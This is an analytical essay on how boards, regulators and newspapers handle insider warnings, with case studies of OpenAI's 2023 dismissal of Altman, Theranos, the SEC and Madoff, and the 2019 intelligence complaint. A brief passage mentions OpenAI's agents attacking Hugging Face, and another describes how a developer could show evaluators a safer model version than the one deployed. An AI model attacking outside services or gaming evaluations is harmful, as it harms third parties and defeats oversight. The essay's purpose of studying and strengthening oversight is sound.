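Sutskever relied heavily on what Murati told him and "fully believed" her. The memo's account of why Altman had left an earlier job came from another executive, Brad Lightcap, by way of Murati, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other people, but he couldn't recall any discussion of doing so. Asked why he hadn't approached them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In 2025 he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, but he didn't say his conclusions were wrong.

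*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) covers the allegation closest to AI safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board, and that she believed this was untrue. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, with her screenshots. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Kwon could probably have settled the point in a short conversation. Murati's sworn testimony makes the allegation more credible, but it isn't independent of the screenshots, which also came from her.

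In the example of ten insiders, each insider is six times as likely to report a sound warning as an unsound one. If one warning in five is sound, a single report raises the chance that the warning is sound to 60%, and a second independent report raises it to 90%. If the second insider is only repeating what the first told her, the chance stays at 60%. Sutskever had some experiences of his own to report, including that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors therefore had stronger evidence than a single report would provide, but rather less than two independent reports would.

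The directors also had firsthand experiences with Altman that didn't depend on Murati. McCauley testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News. Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, though she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. These experiences better support the charge the directors eventually made in public, that Altman hadn't been candid with them, than the charges about how he treated his executives.

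The dismissal had less independent support than its four signatures suggest, because one of the signers was Sutskever, who had written the accusation. Without him, the independent directors were only half of the board. He also had a quarrel with Altman, which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave as the real explanation. Scott wrote to colleagues on November 19 that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Scott's account also calls for some caution, since he worked for OpenAI's largest investor, which wanted Altman back. Sutskever's evidence could still be true, but his grievance was a good reason for someone else to check it.

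### Was it safe to check?

Sutskever's secrecy had a serious argument behind it. Suppose a board that questions nobody accepts 80% of sound warnings and 20% of unsound ones, like the single reviewer in the earlier example, and that interviewing witnesses would improve these figures to 95% and 10%. But there is also some chance, q, that the accused executive hears about the interviews and stops the inquiry. If a sound warning and an unsound one are equally likely, and missing one is as bad as wrongly accepting the other, interviews are worthwhile only if

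(1 − q)(0.95 − 0.10) > 0.80 − 0.20

or if q is below about 29%. Sutskever evidently thought the risk was much higher. He knew Altman well, and he may have been right.

But the risk falls sharply once the executive has lost his powers. The directors could have put Altman on leave and told the staff that a law firm would interview witnesses and report by a certain date. News of the suspension would have spread within hours and might have provoked the same revolt. But the directors would have been asking employees to wait for findings, which is easier than asking them to accept a firing without any. In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

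### Five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16 and named Murati interim chief executive. In the next day's announcement they said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Other people soon offered their own explanations for the dismissal. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say that there had been an "evil coup". Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces text messages from the court record in which Altman told Murati on November 19 that staff thought the directors wanted OpenAI's technology to go to its rival Anthropic. The directors did hold a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend, according to Sutskever's deposition, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.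 Sutskever opposed the idea, the other directors were a lot more supportive, and the talks ended almost at once. He didn't know which side had approached the other, and nothing in his testimony suggests that a merger was the reason for the dismissal.

By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and issued a second statement. They wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

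Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left with him, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so a departing team could expect to continue much the same work. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Altman returned with a new board, and McCauley and Toner left.

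The seven hundred people who signed the letter against the directors hadn't reached their views separately. Altman had urged Murati by text to get a petition of everyone saying they would quit. He had asked earlier that day whether the team should send a letter, though, so employees may already have had one. Some signed for reasons that had little to do with Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. Sutskever said he was trying to save the company from destruction. Hardly any of the signatories had seen the charges against Altman. The letter was therefore strong evidence that the staff would leave, but weak evidence that the charges were false.

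### What confidentiality cost

The directors kept Murati's part in the affair out of their announcements, and most of her colleagues didn't know about it when they signed the letter under her name. This protected her but deprived the directors of their best argument to the staff, that the person now running the company had supplied much of the evidence against her predecessor. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team this herself. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that her own support could decide it.

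Murati, by contrast, testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that Altman was not always candid with her. But she supported his return and criticised the directors for not following a process that people could trust. She said their handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…*. In June 2026 she added that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. One can believe both that an executive sometimes deceives his colleagues and that dismissing him overnight would do more damage than keeping him.

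Murati's position makes it doubtful that openness alone would have saved the decision. By November 19, as she told Altman, the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. She knew more about the case than almost anyone, and she still wanted him back. The directors seem to have assumed that someone who gave them evidence of a problem would also support their remedy. Toner said Murati had told them she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision, while they thought that was partly her job. The directors needed to settle this with her before they voted.

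The directors could still have said more without exposing any informant. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT came from her own experience. Field also lists an allegation that Altman hadn't been open about his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund. A dated list of the times he had misinformed the board would have let employees assess the claims and Altman respond to each one. The directors may have feared a lawsuit, and Altman wondered in his texts whether they were preparing to sue him. But they could have shown such a list to senior staff and Microsoft in confidence, and there is no sign that they did so before the announcement.

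Altman disputes this entire account. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The directors dismissed him before he could make that case to them.

### The outside review

After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important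 stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

Both sides can find support in these findings. The finding that Altman's conduct didn't require a dismissal doesn't mean the dismissal was wrong, and the criticism of the process fits what Sutskever later said under oath. The finding about safety is harder to assess. If Altman misled Murati about a safety review, that was both a breach of trust and a safety matter. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board can't accept false statements about a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

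Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. But they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have been removed would have reopened the crisis. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't tell whom the lawyers believed about the safety review, or whether they asked Kwon.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

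Sutskever was a founder of OpenAI and sat on its board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose account of being punished for a security memo appeared earlier, was a junior researcher. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written the memo in 2023 about OpenAI's weak defences against spies. He said he first shared it with colleagues and a few leaders, and sent it to a couple of directors only after a security incident some weeks later.

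OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner said the incident happened after a memo he wrote while working there, so either one account is wrong or they concern different events.

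Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI has said publicly how the directors responded to his memo. The board could have checked the memo without an informant's secret testimony, by having a security firm test the company's defences for a few weeks. In that respect it was a much easier warning to handle than Sutskever's. But if Aschenbrenner's account is true, managers found out that he had written to the directors, and the directors didn't prevent his reprimand. That would help to explain why Sutskever used disappearing email.

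### What a board can and cannot do

A board can act on a warning within a day, without a court's permission or proof that anyone broke the law. OpenAI's directors removed a chief executive the day after signing a document. California's attorney general issued a subpoena about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he generally has to show a violation of law or a public nuisance. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, which is a much lower standard. Directors can also demand any company document and stop a release that no statute forbids.

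A board has authority over the company, but not over the people and computers that make it valuable. OpenAI's staff could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible view of a nonprofit director's duties, but it failed as a threat because the staff had somewhere else to work and the directors had no way to stop them from leaving. By contrast, employees who dislike a regulator's order can't overturn it by resigning together.

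Board members who act on a warning can also lose their seats for it. If an insider had confided in Toner or McCauley in October 2023, by December Altman would have been back in charge and the board would have been mostly new. Campbell was concerned that the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Murati told the court that Altman kept leading the company as he had before.

In the example of ten insiders, 78% of sound warnings got past a single reviewer. If staff and investors reverse half of the board's decisions, only 39% of sound warnings have any lasting effect. But few decisions are as easy to reverse as the dismissal of a popular chief executive. Seven hundred people would have much less reason to resign if a board delayed one model by a month while outsiders repeated a test.

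## Theranos: a director, two regulators and a newspaper

OpenAI's directors believed the insiders who came to them and acted quickly. In 2014, a director of Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, listened to two junior employees in private but sided with the founder. Similar warnings went to New York State's health department, a federal laboratory regulator and the Wall Street Journal, so the case allows a rough comparison of four recipients. The comparison covers only how they treat sound warnings, because the insiders were right about the company's device.

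Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. According to the appeals court's opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026), the company developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on its own device, the Edison. It ran other tests on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified. It began testing Walgreens customers in the autumn of 2013.

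### What two laboratory workers saw

Erika Cheung joined Theranos straight from college. She ran quality controls, in which a technician puts a sample of known concentration into a machine and checks that the result falls within an acceptable range. She testified that about one check in four failed. When Theranos later reviewed its records, one limit it used was two standard deviations either side of the expected value. Under that limit, a working machine fails only about one check in twenty by chance.

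She testified that staff would also delete up to two of six data points to get the result they wanted, BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* reports. When she raised her concerns, a manager told her that her job was to process patients' samples, ABC11 reports.

Her colleague Tyler Shultz found that results varied widely when staff retested the same blood. He also noticed that Theranos used commercial equipment instead of the Edison for its quality audits, according to NPR (2022). Mark Pandori, a former director of the laboratory, described the same practice in proficiency testing, which regulators require as a neutral measure of a test's quality. Theranos ran the proficiency tests on other companies' machines but tested patients' samples on its own machines. The official results therefore didn't measure the Edison's performance, and only an insider was likely to know that.

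### Who heard the warnings

| Recipient | What it could check | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| George Shultz, a director | Anything the board could demand from the company | Sided with Holmes |
| New York State's health department | Proficiency results that Theranos submitted | Unclear |
| Federal laboratory regulator | The laboratory itself and its records | Inspected in late 2015 and imposed sanctions in July 2016 |
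| Wall Street Journal | Insiders' accounts and any documents it could obtain | Published its first exposé in October 2015 |

Tyler Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes on April 11, 2014, after eight months at the company, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). The company's president, Sunny Balwani, dismissed them. Shultz and Cheung then had dinner with Shultz's grandfather George, a former Secretary of State who sat on the board. According to Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021), Cheung told the jury that they described problems with the hardware, software and quality controls.

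George Shultz heard from two people with firsthand experience, which is more than OpenAI's directors had for some of their charges against Altman, but he still believed Holmes. Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* describes him as an investor as well as a director, so he stood to lose money if his grandson was right. Even without a background in laboratory medicine, he could have asked the board to send blood from the same volunteers to Theranos and to another laboratory. The board could have done this in 2014 without telling Holmes who had complained. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai later compared Theranos with two competitors and found that it produced 1.6 times as many abnormal results, according to Fortune (2016).

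According to Longreads (2016), Tyler Shultz also complained in 2014, under an alias, to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme that included Theranos. He alleged that the company doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. BioSpace's *The 27-Year Old Who Blew Up Theranos* places the complaint after his grandfather had rebuffed him, but Longreads gives only the year, so the order is uncertain.

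These officials were a sensible choice, because they knew what proficiency testing was for and could recognise an attempt to get around it. But they couldn't tell from the results in their files which machine had produced them, and the laboratory was in California. It is unclear what New York did with the complaint. The state's current form, the New York State Department of Health's *Wadsworth Center Division of Laboratory Quality and Certification Facility Complaint Form* (2024), states that the division doesn't investigate every complaint, even in the areas it regulates.

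### The federal inspection

Cheung resigned after about six months and complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. CMS inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in late 2015. The Ninth Circuit describes the visit as unannounced, but Theranos called it "scheduled" in a public statement.

According to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, the inspectors finished their on-site work on November 20 and received the last important information from the company on December 23. On January 25, 2016, CMS sent Theranos a list of deficiencies. The laboratory had failed five of the main conditions in federal regulations, which concerned blood-cell testing, its analytic systems, its director, its technical supervisor and its testing staff. CMS also found that the laboratory had no quality-control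 procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014. Tyler Shultz had emailed Holmes about the laboratory's practices a month earlier.

CMS found that the problems in blood-cell testing posed "immediate jeopardy". BioSpace's *Federal Regulators Find Conditions at Theranos Lab That Pose “Immediate Jeopardy”* quotes the definition, which covers violations that have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury, harm or death. CMS could therefore act before a patient was hurt and didn't have to estimate how many might be, whereas a covered employee under SB 53 must make that estimate.

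CMS gave Theranos ten days to show that it had fixed the problems, then extended the deadline to February 12. The company had to identify the patients affected, say what it had done for them and explain how it would keep the failures from happening again. It replied that it expected "no patient impact" from several of the problems. The inspectors rejected this because Theranos hadn't shown how it reached that conclusion. They also noticed that the reply cited exhibits it didn't include and promised audits without a procedure for them. A reviewer without laboratory expertise might have accepted the reply, or spent months working out what was missing.

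In March, CMS proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate, fine it $10,000 a day, stop its Medicare payments and ban its owners and director from running a laboratory for two years (Dark Daily, 2016). It imposed sanctions on July 7 (The Dark Report, 2016). Theranos settled the following April. CMS dropped the revocation and reduced the fine to $30,000 (Grant, *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*).

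The final fine was tiny, but the inspection had already forced the company to examine its records. Theranos hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to answer the inspectors. He concluded that the Edison was unsuitable for patients and had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". The company voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. Doctors received corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results, according to Dark Daily.

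These voided results are better evidence than the criminal verdicts that the insiders were right. One jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, while another convicted Balwani of defrauding both.

Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no finding on several of the insiders' allegations, including that the company cheated on proficiency tests and that an employee deleted quality-control data. It also said that the finding of immediate jeopardy concerned only blood-cell testing, and that its Arizona laboratory processed over 90% of its tests. Inspectors may have been unable to prove what someone had deleted, so the lack of a finding doesn't clear the company. But the case shows that a warning like Cheung's letter can lead a regulator to act if it gives inspectors a good reason to look, even if they don't confirm every part of it.

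An earlier inspection suggests that a complaint helps inspectors find problems. In December 2013, an inspector found that the laboratory fell short of the required standards on at least ten blood tests, according to The Verge's *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*. Theranos said no patient samples were affected, and it continued to expand. Two years later, inspectors who had a complaint found far more serious problems. The complaint may have helped them know where to look, though the laboratory had also tested many more patients by then.

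### Was CMS fast?

CMS took about nine weeks from the end of its visit to find immediate jeopardy, and more than five months after that to impose sanctions. The trial reports don't clearly date Cheung's letter, so it's unclear how quickly CMS responded to it. MassDevice mentions the letter together with her resignation, and if she wrote it then, CMS took well over a year to inspect. If she wrote it in 2015, CMS may have responded within weeks.

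The process was slow for patients, with more than 21 months passing between Tyler Shultz's email to Holmes and the finding of immediate jeopardy. Most of that delay came before CMS entered the laboratory, while the company ignored its staff and a director trusted its founder. A recipient who acts promptly can't make up for the time an insider has already lost raising concerns elsewhere.

### Three sources for one newspaper

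John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal couldn't enter the laboratory or demand its records, but his inside sources included Cheung, Tyler Shultz and Adam Rosendorff, who had directed the laboratory until November 2014. Carreyrou told NPR that he couldn't have broken the story without these three, and that having Cheung and Shultz corroborate it was "absolutely critical".

In the example of ten insiders, if one warning in five is sound, three independent reports raise the chance that a particular warning is sound to 98%. Cheung and Shultz had compared notes, so it may be safer to count them as one source and Rosendorff as a second, which gives 90%. The sources had also seen different parts of the problem. Cheung ran the quality controls, while Rosendorff had to explain odd results when doctors and patients complained. Holmes's lawyers later spent nearly four and a half days in court attacking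 Rosendorff's competence, but a story with three sources could still be credible if one of them was in doubt.

Publicity was also the riskiest route for the sources. Cheung testified that a man waited in a car all day outside her new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, a lawyer for Theranos, accusing her of stealing trade secrets and defaming the company. She expected Theranos to sue her for talking to Carreyrou, whom she called her "final resort". In depositions summarised by BenefitsPRO (2017), former staff described a workplace ruled by secrecy and fear. Such fear probably left fewer people willing to talk to the board, regulators or the press. The federal trade-secret immunity came too late to protect even Cheung's letter to CMS.

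### Press and regulators at the same time

The dates don't support concluding simply that CMS succeeded where the director failed, or that the Journal made the regulators act. Another federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, inspected two Theranos sites from August 25 to September 16, 2015, according to Dark Daily. The Journal published its first story in October, and CMS was still collecting information in December. CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so the visit combined a routine check with a response to a complaint. CMS might have inspected that autumn even if Cheung had never written.

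The press and regulatory inquiries then helped each other. The Journal reported the inspectors' findings before CMS's January letter became public, according to Fortune (2016). In the spring, minutes after a redacted version of the inspection report came out, the Journal published a detailed analysis of the full 121-page report. Fortune inferred that the Journal's sources included CMS officials, senior people at Theranos, or both. Public attention may have made it harder for CMS to accept a weak answer from a famous company, though nothing in its letter shows this.

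CMS made Theranos review two years of results, which the Journal had no power to do. But CMS's letter was private and wouldn't by itself have told investors about the problem, and some of them testified that Holmes played down the inspection in 2016. If the Journal had never published, the inspectors would probably still have found that the laboratory broke the rules, but Theranos might have had more room to negotiate in private. Without the inspection, the company could have kept denying the Journal's story while patients relied on its results.

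### What AI inspectors would lack

CMS did well on most of the five questions to ask about any recipient. It was independent of Theranos, its inspectors understood laboratories, and it could take away the certificate the company needed. Most of these advantages are missing for AI, and regulators that have them don't always use them, as the SEC's failure over Madoff shows.

A quality control works because everyone knows the right answer in advance. The Ninth Circuit compared the Edison to a toaster model that keeps burning bread, and held that Cheung needed no special training to infer that something was wrong with it. The researcher with the bioweapon result has no sample of known danger to compare with her model's answers. Even in the Theranos case, Pandori said that only an expert would see why some differences between machines mattered, though laboratory experts at least agree on how to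 measure those differences.

The inspectors could also point to specific regulations that Theranos had broken. But under SB 53, large AI developers write much of their own safety framework. Inspectors can still catch a company failing its own standards. The Edison often failed the accuracy requirements that Theranos itself had set, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*. This check won't work, though, if a company sets standards that are easy to meet.

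Regulators' access to companies is a larger gap. CMS inspectors walked into the laboratory and read its records, while California's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI. He also has no certificate to revoke, so he has to persuade a judge before he can stop anything. The European Commission's new powers over AI models are closer to those of CMS.

Outsiders could also buy a Theranos blood test and compare the result with another laboratory's. They can test an AI model in much the same way once it is on sale, but not while its developer uses it only internally. Theranos could void a bad result and send the doctor a corrected one, but nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions that a model has given someone.

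An AI company could easily repeat the trick with the proficiency tests by giving evaluators a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers or staff use. The evaluators' report might be accurate about that version, and an inspector would need an insider to tell her that customers or staff were using a different one.

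## Madoff and the 2019 intelligence complaint

A complaint helped federal inspectors find the faults in Theranos's laboratory. The SEC received complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff for sixteen years and opened five inquiries, but its staff neglected the warnings and never discovered his fraud. In 2019, the official who reviewed an intelligence employee's complaint about President Trump found it credible within two weeks, but the head of the intelligence community refused to send it to Congress. The complaint still became public 44 days after the employee submitted it.

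### Six complaints about Madoff

Madoff told clients that he was investing their money in shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency hadn't caught him. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He presented the findings at a September 2009 hearing, which the Senate Banking Committee published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). The committee's chairman put the amount stolen at $50 billion or more.

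Kotz counted six substantive complaints, two of which reached the SEC more than once.

| Date | Source | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Allegations about an associate who placed all his clients' money with Madoff | Investigated the associate and made sure his clients got their money back, but didn't investigate where Madoff had found the money |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | Opened an investigation only after the third version |
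| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Examined Madoff's firm, mainly for a different offence |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, which SEC staff found | Opened a second, nearly identical examination |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | Opened no separate inquiry |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Opened no separate inquiry |

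Markopolos was an outsider who had never worked for Madoff. He reasoned that Madoff's returns were too steady and his claimed options trades too large to be real. In his 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 warning signs and said a Ponzi scheme was highly likely.

Two publications had also questioned Madoff's returns in 2001, and the SEC knew about both articles. The publicity didn't stop him either, perhaps because journalists couldn't demand the records that would have shown he wasn't trading.

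### One phone call

Experts who advised Kotz said the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. The SEC came close to doing this several times. In 1992, its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which securities, but they got them from Madoff instead of the company. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' association NASD for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to read. Kotz pointed out that there would have been very little data, since Madoff wasn't making the trades.

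In the other examination, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades reported no activity in his account for the period. The assistant director who received this answer didn't follow it up, and the examiners testified that he hadn't shared it with them. The investigators who took up Markopolos's complaint learned from NASD that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, and they didn't follow up either. They drafted a letter seeking documents from his supposed trading partners in Europe but decided not to send it.

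Kotz had evidence beyond hindsight that the warning was clear before Madoff confessed. His staff asked the Depository Trust Company about particular dates and saw immediately that Madoff's trading was far below the volume he claimed. Several private firms with no legal power to demand documents had also looked at the same warning signs before the confession and decided not to invest.

Kotz gave several reasons for the failure. Managers wanted to complete a certain number of examinations each year, and one team had to leave Madoff's firm before it felt ready. Many examiners were junior, and they spent hours with Madoff, who told them he was on the shortlist to be the SEC's next chairman. He steered them towards front-running, the offence of trading ahead of a client's order, which some understood better than Ponzi schemes. When they caught him in contradictions, they usually accepted his explanations.

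The staff also discounted Markopolos's evidence because he wasn't an insider and had mentioned a bounty. But he could have collected a bounty only for front-running, which he thought unlikely, and not for the Ponzi scheme he wanted them to investigate.

Bribery doesn't seem to explain the SEC's failures. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff had influenced anyone's work. Markopolos, who had feared corruption, told the senators that the cause was incompetence. So a reviewer can be independent of the accused, have every legal power it needs, and still miss a fraud for sixteen years.

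The inquiries also did some harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest. If the accused learns of a review, as Madoff did, he can use its result as an endorsement. A refused warning can therefore make matters worse, which the earlier example of ten insiders did not take into account. An AI company could similarly cite a state inquiry that ended without action. A regulator could make this harder by stating, when it closes a case, what it checked, for example that it read the company's test reports but did not repeat the tests.

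### Why the SEC never put the complaints together

The SEC opened its two examinations in different offices, and for a time neither team knew about the other. The New York examiners found out from Madoff, who told them that he had already given the information they wanted to their colleagues in Washington. Kotz said this embarrassed them and made it hard to keep pressing him.

The SEC's Boston office understood Markopolos's complaint and wanted it investigated, but sent it to New York, where Madoff worked, partly because the agency had been discouraging offices from hoarding cases. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to stress how serious the complaint was, and Boston later checked that someone had taken the case. It could do nothing more once New York had it. Kotz thought that Boston would probably have uncovered the scheme if it had kept the complaint.

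According to Kotz, nobody considered the complaints together. The earlier example suggests how much this mattered. If the chance that a firm is running a Ponzi scheme is 1% before any accusation, and an accusation is six times as likely when the scheme is real, a single accusation raises that chance to only about 6%. A busy examiner might reasonably set it aside. Four independent accusations raise the chance to 93%.

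By the end of October 2005, the SEC had warnings about Madoff from four sources: Markopolos, the hedge fund manager, the firm whose emails it had found and the anonymous investor. They weren't fully independent, since at least three relied on similar oddities in his returns and options trading. But even if we count them as only two independent sources, the chance is 27%, more than enough to justify calling the Depository Trust Company.

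### What the SEC changed

According to Compliance Week, a tip before 2009 could reach the SEC through an email box, an industry body or a phone call to any of the agency's thousands of employees. The SEC had no good way to collect and compare these tips. In *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009), it promised a central system that would look for links between complaints that staff might miss when reading them one at a time. It also planned to hire people with trading experience and to check more often with outside firms that clients' assets existed. In *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure*, Khuzami and Walsh (2009) announced an Office of Market Intelligence to handle tips. They ran the two divisions that had missed the fraud, and they didn't try to defend the SEC's handling of it.

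Kotz's office recommended in the SEC's *Program Improvements Needed Within the Division of Enforcement* (2009) that at least two people with experience of the subject review a tip before the SEC drops it, and that the system record who made the decision and why. According to the National Law Review, at least two SEC attorneys now evaluate every tip.

The value of a second reviewer depends on what the SEC does when the two disagree. If two reviewers like the one in the example of ten insiders judge each tip independently, and the SEC drops a tip only when both reject it, 93% of sound warnings and 14% of unsound ones get through, compared with 78% and 8% for a single reviewer. If both must approve it, the figures are 62% and 2%. The first rule seems better for deciding whether to investigate, because an unsound tip at that stage mostly takes up staff time and doesn't yet expose anyone to bad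 publicity.

The SEC also asked Congress for more power to reward whistleblowers out of the money it collects from wrongdoers. Congress agreed in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC set up an Office of the Whistleblower to run the programme. This was quite a change for an agency whose investigators had held Markopolos's interest in a bounty against him. Rewards should bring in people who would otherwise stay silent, but they probably also bring in more weak tips, so the SEC needs staff who can assess tips competently even more.

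The SEC already receives about 35,000 online reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025). Having two attorneys each spend an hour on every report would take about forty full-time attorneys. A state office that receives a few dozen warnings about AI could assign a second reader much more easily, but it would need to find two people who understood the warnings.

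The reforms do much less for tipsters. The National Law Review advises them not to expect updates, so the OpenAI whistleblowers who wrote to the SEC in 2024 may never learn what it did with their complaint. A tipster who hears nothing has no deadline after which she can conclude that the SEC has failed and try someone else.

### The August 2019 complaint

American intelligence employees have a confidential route to Congress with fixed deadlines. An employee who wants to report an "urgent concern" to Congress can first take it to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three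 days.

The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received such a complaint on August 12, 2019. It alleged that in a July 25 phone call, Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to help Trump's re-election campaign. The employee had heard from White House officials that Trump had asked for an investigation of Joe Biden, who was a likely opponent, and Biden's son.

Atkinson answered on August 26, the last day permitted, in a letter to the acting director, Joseph Maguire. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) had confirmed that the employee was authorised to access the information and sources in the complaint and knew much of the subject well. The employee hadn't heard the call, but Atkinson wrote that other information supported the allegation. He had also found some signs of "an arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate, but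 decided they didn't make the complaint less credible.

The SEC's staff had doubted Markopolos for similar reasons. He also lacked firsthand knowledge and might have had a motive of his own, so they discounted his evidence. Atkinson instead looked for other evidence, which is a much better way to deal with a source who may be biased.

His review was still shallow in one important respect. He didn't ask for the records of the call, the best evidence of what Trump had said, before making his judgment. He expected long negotiations with the White House and thought he was very unlikely to get the records before the deadline. On August 26, he asked for access to them and a promise to preserve them. The deadline led him to judge quickly from incomplete evidence. That was probably acceptable because he had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible, and the committees could ask for the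 records themselves.

### A veto on legal grounds

Maguire's seven days ended on September 2, and he didn't forward the complaint. He had consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law. Its lawyers concluded in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), dated September 3, that he didn't have to forward it. They took no position on whether the allegation was true. They relied on the law's definition of an urgent concern, which covers serious problems relating to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. They argued that a president talking to a foreign leader was conducting diplomacy, and that he isn't a member of the intelligence community. If the complaint didn't meet the definition, none of the later steps applied, including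 the seven-day deadline.

Atkinson had argued that the matter fell under the director's authority because the director is responsible for intelligence work on foreign interference in elections. He added that an official who secretly sought foreign help might be exposed to pressure from any foreign intelligence service that knew about it. The lawyers replied that even if the director had a duty to counter interference, the phone call was still not an intelligence activity. Their reading fits the definition's wording fairly well, and other parts of the same law use "intelligence activities" to mean work intelligence agencies do.

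It is harder to say who should decide whether a complaint reaches the committees. Atkinson believed that the director had to forward even a complaint that the inspector general had found not credible or not urgent, and that the employee could then contact the committees directly. Neither official could then block a complaint. The Justice Department's reading allowed lawyers in the president's administration to stop a complaint about the president before the committees saw it. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which represents inspectors general across the government, objected that the opinion had "effectively overruled" Atkinson and might discourage whistleblowers. The Office of Legal Counsel replied in October that it had only followed the law's plain language.

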